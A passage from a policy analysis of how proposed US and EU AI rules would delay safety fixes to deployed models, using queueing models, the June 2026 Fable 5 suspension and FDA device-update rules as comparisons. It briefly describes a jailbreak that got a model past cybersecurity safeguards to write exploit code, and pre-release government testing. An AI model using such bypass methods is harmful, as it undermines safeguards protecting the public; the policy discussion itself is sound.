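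The Secretary can avoid much of this delay by making the order depend on whether "specified safeguards" are present, which the bill allows. For example, if an order banned a model only while it lacked a working classifier for a certain attack, the developer could resume service once it installed one. The order must also state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, but the Secretary can issue an order even when nobody knows of a fix.

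### The newer bills

According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act would still use private verification organisations and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. If the revision keeps the July definition of a substantial modification, the uncertainty about retrained models will remain.

Targeted News Service reported that Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Private organisations would do the testing for the bill's approval system. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills does not mention updates to approved models or an exception for urgent fixes, and those points matter more for this bill than for any other. If approval covers a named model and stays valid after repairs, most fixes could go out immediately. If it covers only one exact set of weights, every retraining would need new approval.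 Approval of a whole deployed system, including its prompt and classifiers, would be slowest, because even an interim measure would need permission.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention changed versions of released models. In it, Rep. Celeste Maloy speaks of companies doing their homework before systems "go into wide use", which suggests that the sponsors mainly have first releases in mind.

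SAFE's tests would also come before internal deployment, which is when a company uses a model for its own projects. The final text needs to distinguish that from testing a fix. If running a repaired model on the company's own test questions counted as internal deployment, review would begin before the developer knew whether the repair worked. But if evaluators were already on site, they might start checking an urgent fix the same day.

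SAFE includes emergency powers that would start almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. In both SAFE and the July FRONTIER text, the emergency provision lets the government stop a dangerous model quickly, but it does not let a developer release a fix quickly.

Stan reported that the Senate negotiators drafting a power to block unsafe models had not published their bill's text by mid-September, so it was unknown what would trigger that power.

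### Five fixes under each rule

The table applies these rules to five fixes, each meant to reduce a known danger without adding a feature. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. "Small retraining" means a short training run aimed at one behaviour, and "new checkpoint" means a replacement model that has had much more training. The entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, and a regulator or court could disagree with the less certain ones. The row for Illinois and New York is based on the similarity of their laws to California's.

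| Rule | Prompt edit | New classifier | Rollback | Small retraining | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Rarely covered | Not covered if planned | Rarely covered | Covered if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Probably a new assessment, unless planned |
| EU code of practice | Not covered | Not covered if protection improves | Covered if it brings back a serious risk | Covered if it materially weakens the case for safety | Probably a risk assessment before release |
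| California S.B. 53 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on the developer's own test | Probably a report at release |
| New York and Illinois laws | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Check each definition | Probably a report at release |
| Voluntary federal review | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty, but pressure is likely |
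| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably a report at release |
| MONITOR Act | Open | Open | Probably free if the old approval still stands | Open | Probably needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Open | Open | Open | Open | Probably a government test |

These rules are least likely to cover the fixes that developers can make within hours. It is least clear whether they would cover a small retraining. That is a problem because retraining may be the only lasting way to fix a behaviour that a prompt or filter cannot correct.

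Nearly every rule seems to allow a rollback without a new review, but only because the older version has already met the law's requirements. A law that requires approval should state that a version's approval remains valid after the developer replaces that version. Otherwise, a company could lose permission to run the version it needs to restore.

A FRONTIER emergency order also covers models made from the one it names. An older version is not made from a newer one, so a developer could perhaps roll back to it unless the order named it too. This would help if the latest update caused the danger, but it would be a loophole if the older version had the same flaw.

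### How an unclear trigger slows fixes that the law does not cover

Suppose an engineer finishes a fix in a day, but the company's lawyers can't tell whether it is a substantial modification. The company can release it and risk a violation, prepare the full report just in case, or ask the regulator and wait for an answer. The last two options delay the fix even if the law turns out not to cover it.

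The July FRONTIER text allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 10% chance that the bill covers a fix, and the report would take a week to write. If the company releases the fix at once and publishes the report seven days later, it could owe up to $7 million, so the expected penalty is at most $700,000. The bill protects reasonable good-faith statements in a report, but that protection does not cover a developer that wrongly concludes it needs no report.

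For a large company, $700,000 is little money and would probably not hold back a fix for a dangerous jailbreak. The bill's category of very large developers starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years. A company would likely be much more cautious under an approval law, because releasing a covered fix without permission would itself be unlawful and the company would soon need the same regulator to approve its next model. If most of the harm from waiting falls on outsiders, the company has even less reason to risk releasing the fix without permission.

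This prediction is based on incentives, and the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI's slower release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at least shows that a developer may hold back a model under a review that is voluntary on paper. But GPT-5.6 was a new model, not a repair, and a company might resist harder if a known flaw were hurting its users.

Leaving the definition to an agency, as the July FRONTIER text does, can prolong the uncertainty. The bill's 180-day deadline looks optimistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes the responsible office in a single line among the definitions, yet the office must produce all the required regulations and reporting systems within the same 180 days.

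If a rule is unclear about which changes require review, it may also affect which fix a company chooses. When a prompt edit is clearly exempt and retraining might not be, the company has a reason to keep editing the prompt even after retraining has become the better fix. It may settle for a broad classifier that blocks many harmless questions, because a more precise fix would mean changing the model. Companies would then record quick fixes, but those fixes would be worse for users.

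## How much time review would add

No AI law in the United States has yet made developers wait for approval of a fix, so there is no average delay to cite. The closest case is Claude Fable 5, which was offline for about 18 days in June 2026 while Anthropic built a new classifier and negotiated the model's return with the government. Those 18 days don't isolate the time review would add, but the case shows that testing is only one source of delay. A fix can easily wait longer for a free reviewer, or for several officials to agree, than it spends in testing.

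### The parts of a review

A review adds time while the developer prepares a file, the file waits in a queue, somebody tests the fix, and officials decide. Answering the officials' questions along the way also takes the developer time.

The file describes the flaw, the change and the developer's own test results. For a retrained classifier, most of this already exists, because a careful developer tests how many attacks the new version blocks and how many harmless requests it flags before putting it into use. Writing that up might take an afternoon. If the regulator wants a new assessment of every serious risk the model poses, preparing the file could take longer than making the fix.

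The wait after that depends on how many other changes arrived before the file. A small shortage of reviewers can make this wait far longer.

Outside testers need access before they can start. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the voluntary federal review in June 2026 and attaches conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property to the government's access. Negotiating these terms during an emergency would waste days, but a developer can settle them when it launches a model and reuse them for every repair. The order also directs agencies to measure models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. A developer can't run that benchmark on its own fix, so it may learn of a problem only after submitting the fix for review.

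A decision takes longer when several bodies share it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the order spread model testing among national security organisations, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, instead of giving CAISI the central role. Each body may notice something the others would miss, but if all of them have to agree, the fix has to wait for the slowest.

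The time added by reviewers' questions is the hardest part of the delay to predict. If an official asks for another test and the developer takes three days to run it, users keep running the flawed version in the meantime. Published review times can leave out the time developers spend responding. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, counts the days it spends reviewing a medical device separately from the days the company takes to reply. A rule that promises a decision in 14 days should therefore state whether the count stops when the regulator asks a question.

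### What can run alongside the developer's own work

Review delays a fix only if it ends after the developer would otherwise have released the fix. Suppose a developer needs four days to test a new classifier and release it in stages, and a review takes seven and a half days: one for the file, one and a half in the queue, three for testing, one for the decision and one for questions. If the review starts when the developer has finished, it adds all seven and a half days. If the review and the developer's testing both start on the day the first working version exists, the review adds three and a half days.

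Testing is the easiest part to overlap, since the developer and outside testers can attack the same classifier at once. But if the developer finds a fault in its own tests and changes the classifier, the outside results will apply to a version nobody will release, and the regulator will have to decide which tests to repeat. Time in the queue can overlap with the developer's work too, if a developer may reserve a place as soon as it confirms a flaw and before it has a fix. The final decision has to wait for the final results, though a rule that states in advance what counts as a pass can shorten it.

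After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced new models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. The promise doesn't make a safeguard's release conditional on the test results. Officials could therefore check urgent fixes with almost no delay to their release, although a faulty fix might already be in use when they found the fault.

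Two governments could also review a model at the same time, but the White House has asked for US tests to come first. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. If each government needed two weeks, testing in turn would take four weeks instead of two. The British tests are voluntary, so a developer can avoid the extra wait by releasing the model without them, but British testers then can't look for flaws before release.

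### How long outside testers have had

Published accounts of pre-release testing tend to give the effort, or a loose period such as "weeks", but not when testers received a model. The clearest numbers are time limits governments have proposed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft of the executive order from May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30.

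Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, and a public release may come later. They limit access but do not set a deadline for a decision. The order creates no licensing requirement, so a developer may legally go ahead when the time is up, though in practice it might hesitate. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process, S&P Global (2026) reported.

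Anthropic said the US government, the UK institute and private testers had "the weeks leading up to the launch" to test Fable 5. It did not say how many of the thousands of hours of testing each group did. The UK institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it to a set of American organisations.

An extra week of testing may uncover a serious flaw, or it may find nothing. Extra time helped CAISI's staff, who built a working attack on ChatGPT Agent only after a second look at flaws they had first dismissed. But thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 did not uncover the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported within days of the launch.

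All these periods are for whole new models. Testing one new classifier is a much smaller job. The tester checks whether it stops the reported attack and close variants, whether older attacks still fail, and how many harmless requests it now blocks. Since Anthropic could evaluate a retrained classifier in one to two hours in 2025, an outside team with the right access and its own test questions could plausibly finish within a day or two. If a 30-day limit meant for new models also applied to a repair like that, most of the wait would be unnecessary.

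### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose a single reviewer at an agency handles every changed model. The numbers here are invented for illustration. An average of 4.8 changes arrive each week (λ, or lambda), and the reviewer can finish an average of 5 (μ, or mu). In theory the reviewer can keep up, but would be busy 96% of the time (ρ, or rho, which equals λ/μ).

The standard model of this situation is called M/M/1. The first M means that changes arrive at random and independently of one another. The second means that review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The 1 means a single reviewer. In this model the average wait before a review begins is

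W = ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.96 / (5 − 4.8) = 4.8 weeks.

A review takes 1/μ, or a fifth of a week (one working day). The average change waits almost five weeks for that review, and about 23 changes are waiting at any moment. The queue builds up because changes arrive in bunches, and the reviewer can't use idle time in a quiet week to get ahead on work that hasn't arrived. The reviewer also has so little spare time that each bunch takes months to clear.

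Now suppose that 0.5 of the 4.8 weekly changes are safety fixes, and that these go to the front of the queue. The reviewer still finishes the current review before starting a fix. Let ρ₁ be the share of the reviewer's time that fixes take up, which is 0.5/5, or 0.1. Let R be the average time left on the current review when a new change arrives. In this model R is λ/μ², or 0.192 weeks. The average waits are then

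- W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁) = 0.192 / 0.9 = 0.213 weeks for safety fixes, or about 1.5 days
- W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)) = 0.192 / (0.9 × 0.04) = 5.3 weeks for everything else.

Giving fixes priority shortens their wait by more than a month. Because there are few fixes, other changes wait only about half a week longer. The table gives the results for some other arrangements, in calendar time.

| Arrangement | Average wait for safety fixes | Average wait for other changes |
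|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits in order of arrival | 4.8 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| Fixes go first | 1.5 days | 5.3 weeks |
| Fixes go first and interrupt the current review | 4 hours | 5.4 weeks |
| Fixes go first, but developers get 4 of the 4.8 changes treated as fixes | 6.7 days | 24 weeks |
| Everyone waits in order of arrival, but the reviewer can finish 6 changes a week | 4.7 days | 4.7 days |

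Priority review speeds up safety fixes only if few changes receive it. If developers can label ordinary product updates as safety fixes, they have a strong incentive to do so, and a real fix then waits almost a week behind those updates. Someone therefore has to check the labels, which also takes time.

The last row may matter most to a legislature. Raising the reviewer's capacity from five changes a week to six cuts the average wait from nearly five weeks to under five days. A budget that covers only the expected number of filings therefore saves money on staff but causes long delays, because an agency can respond quickly only if its staff are sometimes idle.

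The model omits several features of real reviews. Changes don't arrive independently, since a new jailbreak may work on several companies' models in the same week and lead them all to file fixes at once. That would lengthen the wait when speed mattered most. Review times also differ by type, and a prompt edit should take far less time than a new checkpoint. A real agency would have several reviewers, who could share a backlog but might specialise in different risks. The formulas also leave out reviewers' questions, failed tests, repeat filings and the temptation for companies to save up small changes for one large filing.

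Some changes would wait much longer than the average. If changes were reviewed in order of arrival, one in ten would wait more than 11 weeks. These are long-run figures. A new office starts with an empty queue, and at 96% capacity the backlog would take years to grow to its average size. A six-month pilot programme could therefore have short waits even if delays would later reach a month or more.

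### The suspension of Fable 5

The government already knew about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Anthropic released them on June 9, 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) made the weaker claim that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object.

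Amazon's researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

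On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic's 2025 figures indicate that creating and evaluating a retrained classifier takes at least 90 minutes, not counting deployment. The company could hardly have released a tested fix by the deadline, though it could have paused access.

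The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls the use of such a letter on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

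The government gave several reasons for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials said that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have avoided the order. A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had never refused to resolve the issue.

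Anthropic objected that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

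Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this bypass added little danger. They don't fully address the officials' wider worry that someone might reach more of the model's abilities another way. After all, Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard that Anthropic had described as its strongest, although they only reached behaviour that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic then trained the new classifier, which stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says what occasionally gets through is too vague to help an attacker. It did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier flags. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it gives little idea of how much safer the repair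 made it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Where the 18 days went

Neither Anthropic's account nor the press coverage divides the time between building, testing and negotiation. The dates do allow some rough inferences.

Anthropic and officials spent most of the first four days arguing. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but that the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. They also cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. Engineers can start building a classifier during such a dispute, but they can't know whether it will be enough until the two sides agree on what a fix has to do. By June 18, Politico was reporting a possible deal that included a shared way of judging how dangerous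 a jailbreak is.

On June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) says the list was made up of over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The next day, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had had to do to satisfy the government. So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, to users the government had approved by name. Checking who will use a model can evidently be quicker than deciding whether its safeguards are good enough for everyone.

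By June 27 the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed that Fable 5 could safely return, though other agencies had, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new classifier had probably passed most of its tests by then. If so, at least three of the 18 days were spent mainly on deciding whether to let the model return.

In 2025, Anthropic planned on one to ten days to adjust an existing classifier, which suggests a rough upper limit for the engineering time. If that estimate held here, eight to 17 of the 18 days went to something other than building and deploying the fix. The range is wide because the engineering overlapped with the talks, and because a classifier for a new model may have been harder to adjust than the ones Anthropic had in mind.

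Some of the negotiation had nothing to do with the classifier. Lutnick's June 30 letter was based on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. A regulator reviewing only the fix would not first have to settle terms for a company's future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick also reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. That made the clearance less final than a statutory approval would usually be.

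The government stopped the models within about a day of Jassy's call but took two and a half weeks to restore them. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. Speed makes sense for an emergency stop, but if lifting the stop requires more agreement than imposing it, a good fix that is already finished can be delayed while agencies consult one another.

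The case is a poor guide to how long review would take under a law. The government recalled two models under export controls and published no criteria for what would satisfy it. The dispute followed months of hostility between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over military uses of its models. Review under a law with clear tests and a deadline could be faster. It could also be slower for an ordinary fix, because few fixes would get daily meetings with senior officials and the attention of a cabinet secretary.

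The models were also off while Anthropic prepared the fix, so the delay did not prolong the danger that had prompted the order. The suspension did hurt customers. Axios reported that automated work stopped halfway through and that companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Some of those models may have had weaker safeguards, in which case the suspension shifted part of the risk to them. Cybersecurity teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software also lost access for two weeks or longer.

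Anthropic was losing business and had filed for a stock-market listing, so it also had more reason to hurry than a developer whose flawed model kept running during a review.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a similar process at almost the same time, but before release. On June 24, 2026, Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It set the general release for July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

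The preview was therefore due to last 13 days. Review may have added less time than that, because OpenAI said it would keep testing the model during the preview, and it may have done some of that work anyway. OpenAI also had not announced an earlier public date to compare with. It said the process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

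The delay held back a new model rather than a fix to an existing one. People without access to GPT-5.6 could keep using older models, and waiting exposed them to no new flaws. A limited preview suits that situation because any new danger reaches only a few customers while testers look for it.

The same procedure would work badly for most safety fixes, because a fix isn't fully effective until it reaches every user of the flawed version. If OpenAI gave a repaired model to 20 approved companies and left everyone else on the old version, an attacker could keep using the old version. Approving customers one by one would make this worse, because the people most likely to exploit a jailbreak would be the last to receive the fix.

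A replacement model that both closes a jailbreak and adds new abilities is harder to classify, because the government might reasonably want to limit who gets the new abilities, while everyone needs the protection. The developer could immediately release a classifier against the jailbreak to all users of the old model, and put the replacement through the slower preview. This takes extra engineering and isn't possible if only retraining can correct the behaviour, but where it is possible, the length of the preview matters much less to safety.

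## What medical device and drug label rules show

Makers of medical devices already work under the kind of rule that AI developers may face. Their products run on software, and when they find faults after release, they sometimes need a regulator's permission to fix them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports that its decisions on the most common type of filing took an average of 141 days in fiscal year 2025, which would be far too long to wait for a fix to a widely shared jailbreak. But the FDA lets companies release many fixes without review, and anyone writing an AI rule can learn more from those exceptions than from the average.

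### Clearance, approval and later changes

Most moderate-risk devices need 510(k) clearance, named after the section of the law that requires it. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

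A change to a cleared device needs a new 510(k) if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or makes a major change to its intended use. The company decides whether a filing is needed. If it decides that none is, it records its reasons and releases the change, and FDA inspectors can ask for the record later. If the change needs clearance, the company can't legally sell the new version until the FDA clears it.

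The default rule for approved devices is stricter. According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, the company must file a supplement and wait for approval before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA allows a lighter procedure.

Changes to approved devices far outnumber new devices. The consultancy Emergo by UL counted 41 original premarket approvals (PMAs) and 2,210 supplements authorised by the FDA in 2025. That is about 54 supplements for each new approval, though many concern factories or labels rather than software. An AI regulator with only enough staff to review new models could be overwhelmed by changes to existing ones.

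### When a software fix needs a new clearance

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how companies can decide whether a software change to a cleared device requires a new 510(k). The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the rule.

The company first considers why it is making the change. If it wants to improve safety significantly, for example by reducing a known risk or responding to injuries, it will likely need a new 510(k), regardless of its answers to the later questions. This makes some sense, because a change powerful enough to prevent serious injuries may also cause some if the company gets it wrong.

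For other changes, the company works through a flowchart that starts with a question about cybersecurity. If the company makes a change solely to strengthen security, and its analysis finds no other effect on the software or the device, it can usually document the change and release it. The FDA's examples include a patch for a vulnerability the company found itself, and an update that adds encryption and a passcode for remote users. If the analysis does find another effect, the company has to continue to the remaining questions.

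Many jailbreak fixes would fail this test. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 was meant to improve security, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so it changed how the product worked for ordinary users. A patch to a login system would pass much more easily.

The next question is whether the change only restores the device to the specification that the FDA cleared. In one of the FDA's examples, laboratory software cuts off part of a specimen's identification number when the number contains an invalid character, which could attach results to the wrong patient. The cleared specification already described how to handle such characters, so the company can correct the code without filing.

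In two other examples, an analyser wrongly merges new records with old ones, and the fault looks much the same to the laboratory. If a programmer misapplied a correct requirement, the company can fix the code and document the change, but if the requirement itself was badly worded, the company has to change the specification and go on to the questions about risk.

Those questions concern serious harm, meaning death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. A new 510(k) is likely if the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or if it adds or modifies a safeguard needed to prevent such harm. Finally, the company considers whether the change could significantly affect how well the device serves its medical purpose.

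In one example, a surgical robot stops moving when two sensors disagree about its position. The manufacturer widens the permitted disagreement to reduce false alarms, and concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe. The FDA would still expect a new 510(k), because the company has loosened a safeguard against serious injury. Anthropic made the same kind of change in August 2026, when it updated Fable 5's biology safety classifier and let many more harmless questions through.

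A company can usually strengthen an existing safeguard without filing if the old version already controlled the danger. But a working jailbreak of an AI model is good evidence that the old safeguard did not control the danger. An AI rule that copied this exception word for word would exempt routine improvements but still require filings for many emergency repairs.

Two of the FDA's other principles would help with AI updates. A company must compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, so it can't make a large change through a series of small, unreviewed ones. And if it has several changes ready and only one needs clearance, it can release the others immediately, as long as they don't depend on that one. Similarly, an AI developer could release an urgent classifier without waiting for review of the new features planned for the same update.

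A company that is unsure whether to file can ask the FDA. Staff answer simple questions by phone or email, but the agency's target for written feedback on a formal question is up to 70 days. For an urgent fix, waiting that long is no better than going through a review.

### The faster routes

The FDA has several procedures for changes to medical devices and drug labels, and the waits differ widely. Review targets given in "FDA days" don't count the time a company spends answering the agency's formal requests for more information.

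| Route | What it covers | When the company can release the change |
|---|---|---|
| Record in the company's files | Changes too minor to need a filing | Immediately |
| Ordinary 510(k) | Significant changes to a cleared device | After clearance, with a target of 90 FDA days |
| Special 510(k) | Changes to the company's own cleared device that reviewers can judge from a summary | After clearance, usually with a target of 30 days |
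| 180-day supplement | Significant changes to an approved device, including its software | After approval, with a target of 180 FDA days |
| Real-time supplement | Minor changes to an approved device, including its software | After approval, with a target of 90 FDA days |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing methods for an approved device | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA finds it inadequate |
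| "Changes being effected" supplement | Certain label and manufacturing changes that make an approved device safer | Once the FDA acknowledges the filing |

The Special 510(k) saves time because the company sends a summary of its tests instead of the full data. This works only where experts already agree on how to test the change. With a 30-day notice, the company can go ahead when the period ends if the FDA does nothing. If the FDA finds the notice inadequate, it can convert the notice into a supplement with a 135-day review period.

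The "changes being effected" supplement, the original file-and-go route, lets a company file a change and release it before the regulator has finished reviewing it. Under 21 CFR 814.39(d), the company marks the filing clearly, explains the change and gives the date it takes effect. FDA guidance lists examples of such changes, including a new warning, improved instructions and an extra factory inspection step.

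Even this route can involve a short wait. The regulation requires only that the FDA acknowledge receipt of the filing, but the agency tells companies on its web page to wait for confirmation that the change qualifies. If companies must do this, the wait depends on how quickly someone at the FDA checks the filing.

The maker of an approved device can add a warning about a dangerous software fault before the FDA agrees. It generally has to wait for approval to release a repair that affects safety, because software design changes are not on the list of permitted changes. An AI developer could also post a warning as an interim measure, but a warning about a jailbreak would do little to protect the people attackers target.

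### How long reviews take

FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) counts decisions up to June 30, 2026. 510(k)s submitted in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, took an average of 141 days, about 76 with the FDA and 66 with the company. A fifth of these filings had a decision within 60 days, while another fifth took 237 days or more. The figures cover new devices as well as changes to existing ones, so they probably overstate the wait for a small software repair.

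The FDA can meet its own review target while companies wait much longer for a decision. It decided about 98% of fiscal 2025 filings within its target of 90 FDA days. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, it met that target for 99% of the previous year's filings, but the total time averaged 139 days, missing a separate goal of 124. Some companies add to the total time by sending incomplete files or answering slowly.

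MedTech Dive (2026) reported a higher average from the investment bank BTIG, about 156 days for clearances in the first half of 2026. BTIG groups devices by when the FDA cleared them, while the FDA groups them by year of submission, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Draft targets for 2028 to 2032 are similar to the current ones (MedTech Dive, 2026), so a large improvement seems unlikely soon.

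FDA reviewers use most of the time they have. About 40% of the fiscal 2025 decisions on 510(k)s came between day 85 and day 90. For original PMAs and the largest supplements, where the usual target is 180 FDA days, about 40% came between day 178 and day 180. If an AI rule gave a regulator 14 days to review a fix, many fixes would probably wait nearly 14 days, even if they needed only two days of testing.

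The FDA also reviews changes to approved devices close to schedule. It decided 270 of 271 real-time supplements from fiscal 2025 within 90 FDA days. It found 20 of them, or about 7%, not approvable. That suggests reviewers find problems in changes that companies consider minor, although some of the 20 changes may have been safe but lacked enough evidence. Even if all 20 were dangerous, the other 251 also had to go through review.

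### What the law requires for security patches

Congress also gave device makers a duty to patch in December 2022, when it added Section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. A company that applies to sell one must list its software components and show that it has a plan to monitor and address vulnerabilities after release, including a process for handling reports from outsiders.

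The law requires the company to patch known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a reasonably justified regular cycle. The company must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The law doesn't specify a number of days for either requirement.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on medical device cybersecurity after release gives deadlines for addressing uncontrolled risks, where existing safeguards leave an unacceptable chance of patient harm. Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, the company should tell customers, suggest interim protections and prepare a repair plan. It should distribute a tested fix within 60 days. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce a separate duty to report the repair if the company meets both deadlines, knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw and shares information through an industry security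 group.

This encourages speed, but a patch that significantly affects safety may still need clearance. Most of the AI rules discussed earlier regulate when a developer may release a change. The device rules also cover when a manufacturer should have a fix ready. Without that second requirement, a developer could blame the review when it was slow to build a fix.

### The pacemaker update of 2017

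The best-known security repair to a medical device took about a year from public disclosure to approval. In August 2016, Muddy Waters, an investment firm betting against St. Jude Medical's stock, published claims that hackers could attack the company's heart devices through flaws found by the security company MedSec. The Washington Times (2017) reported that St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation. In January 2017, Abbott bought St. Jude and a first update fixed some of the flaws.

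The FDA approved new firmware, the software built into the devices, for Abbott pacemakers on August 23, 2017, according to SecurityWeek. It announced the update six days later. About 465,000 devices in the United States needed it. Without it, an attacker within radio range might have been able to drain a pacemaker's battery or change how it paced the heart. An outside security firm verified that the firmware reduced the vulnerabilities, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017).

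After the FDA approved the fix, each patient still had to visit a clinic to have it installed, which took about three minutes. The American Hospital Association (2017) told its members that the FDA advised doctors to discuss the update at the next regular appointment and decide whether it suited the patient. Someone who had just had a check-up might have waited months. Nobody knew of any patient harmed by the flaws, so the agency could accept the delay.

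It also had reason to be careful, because the update could damage a pacemaker. Abbott published failure rates from earlier firmware updates. Applying those rates to all 465,000 devices gives the following numbers.

| Problem during the update | Published rate | Expected cases among 465,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the device reloads the old firmware | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
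| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |

Fourteen failed pacemakers would be a lot of harm to accept to close a flaw that no attacker was known to have used against a patient. The case for the update would quickly become stronger if attacks began, and weaker if the update caused more failures. If a hurried version had disabled one device in a thousand, it would have affected about 465 patients, and tests on a few hundred devices could easily have missed the problem.

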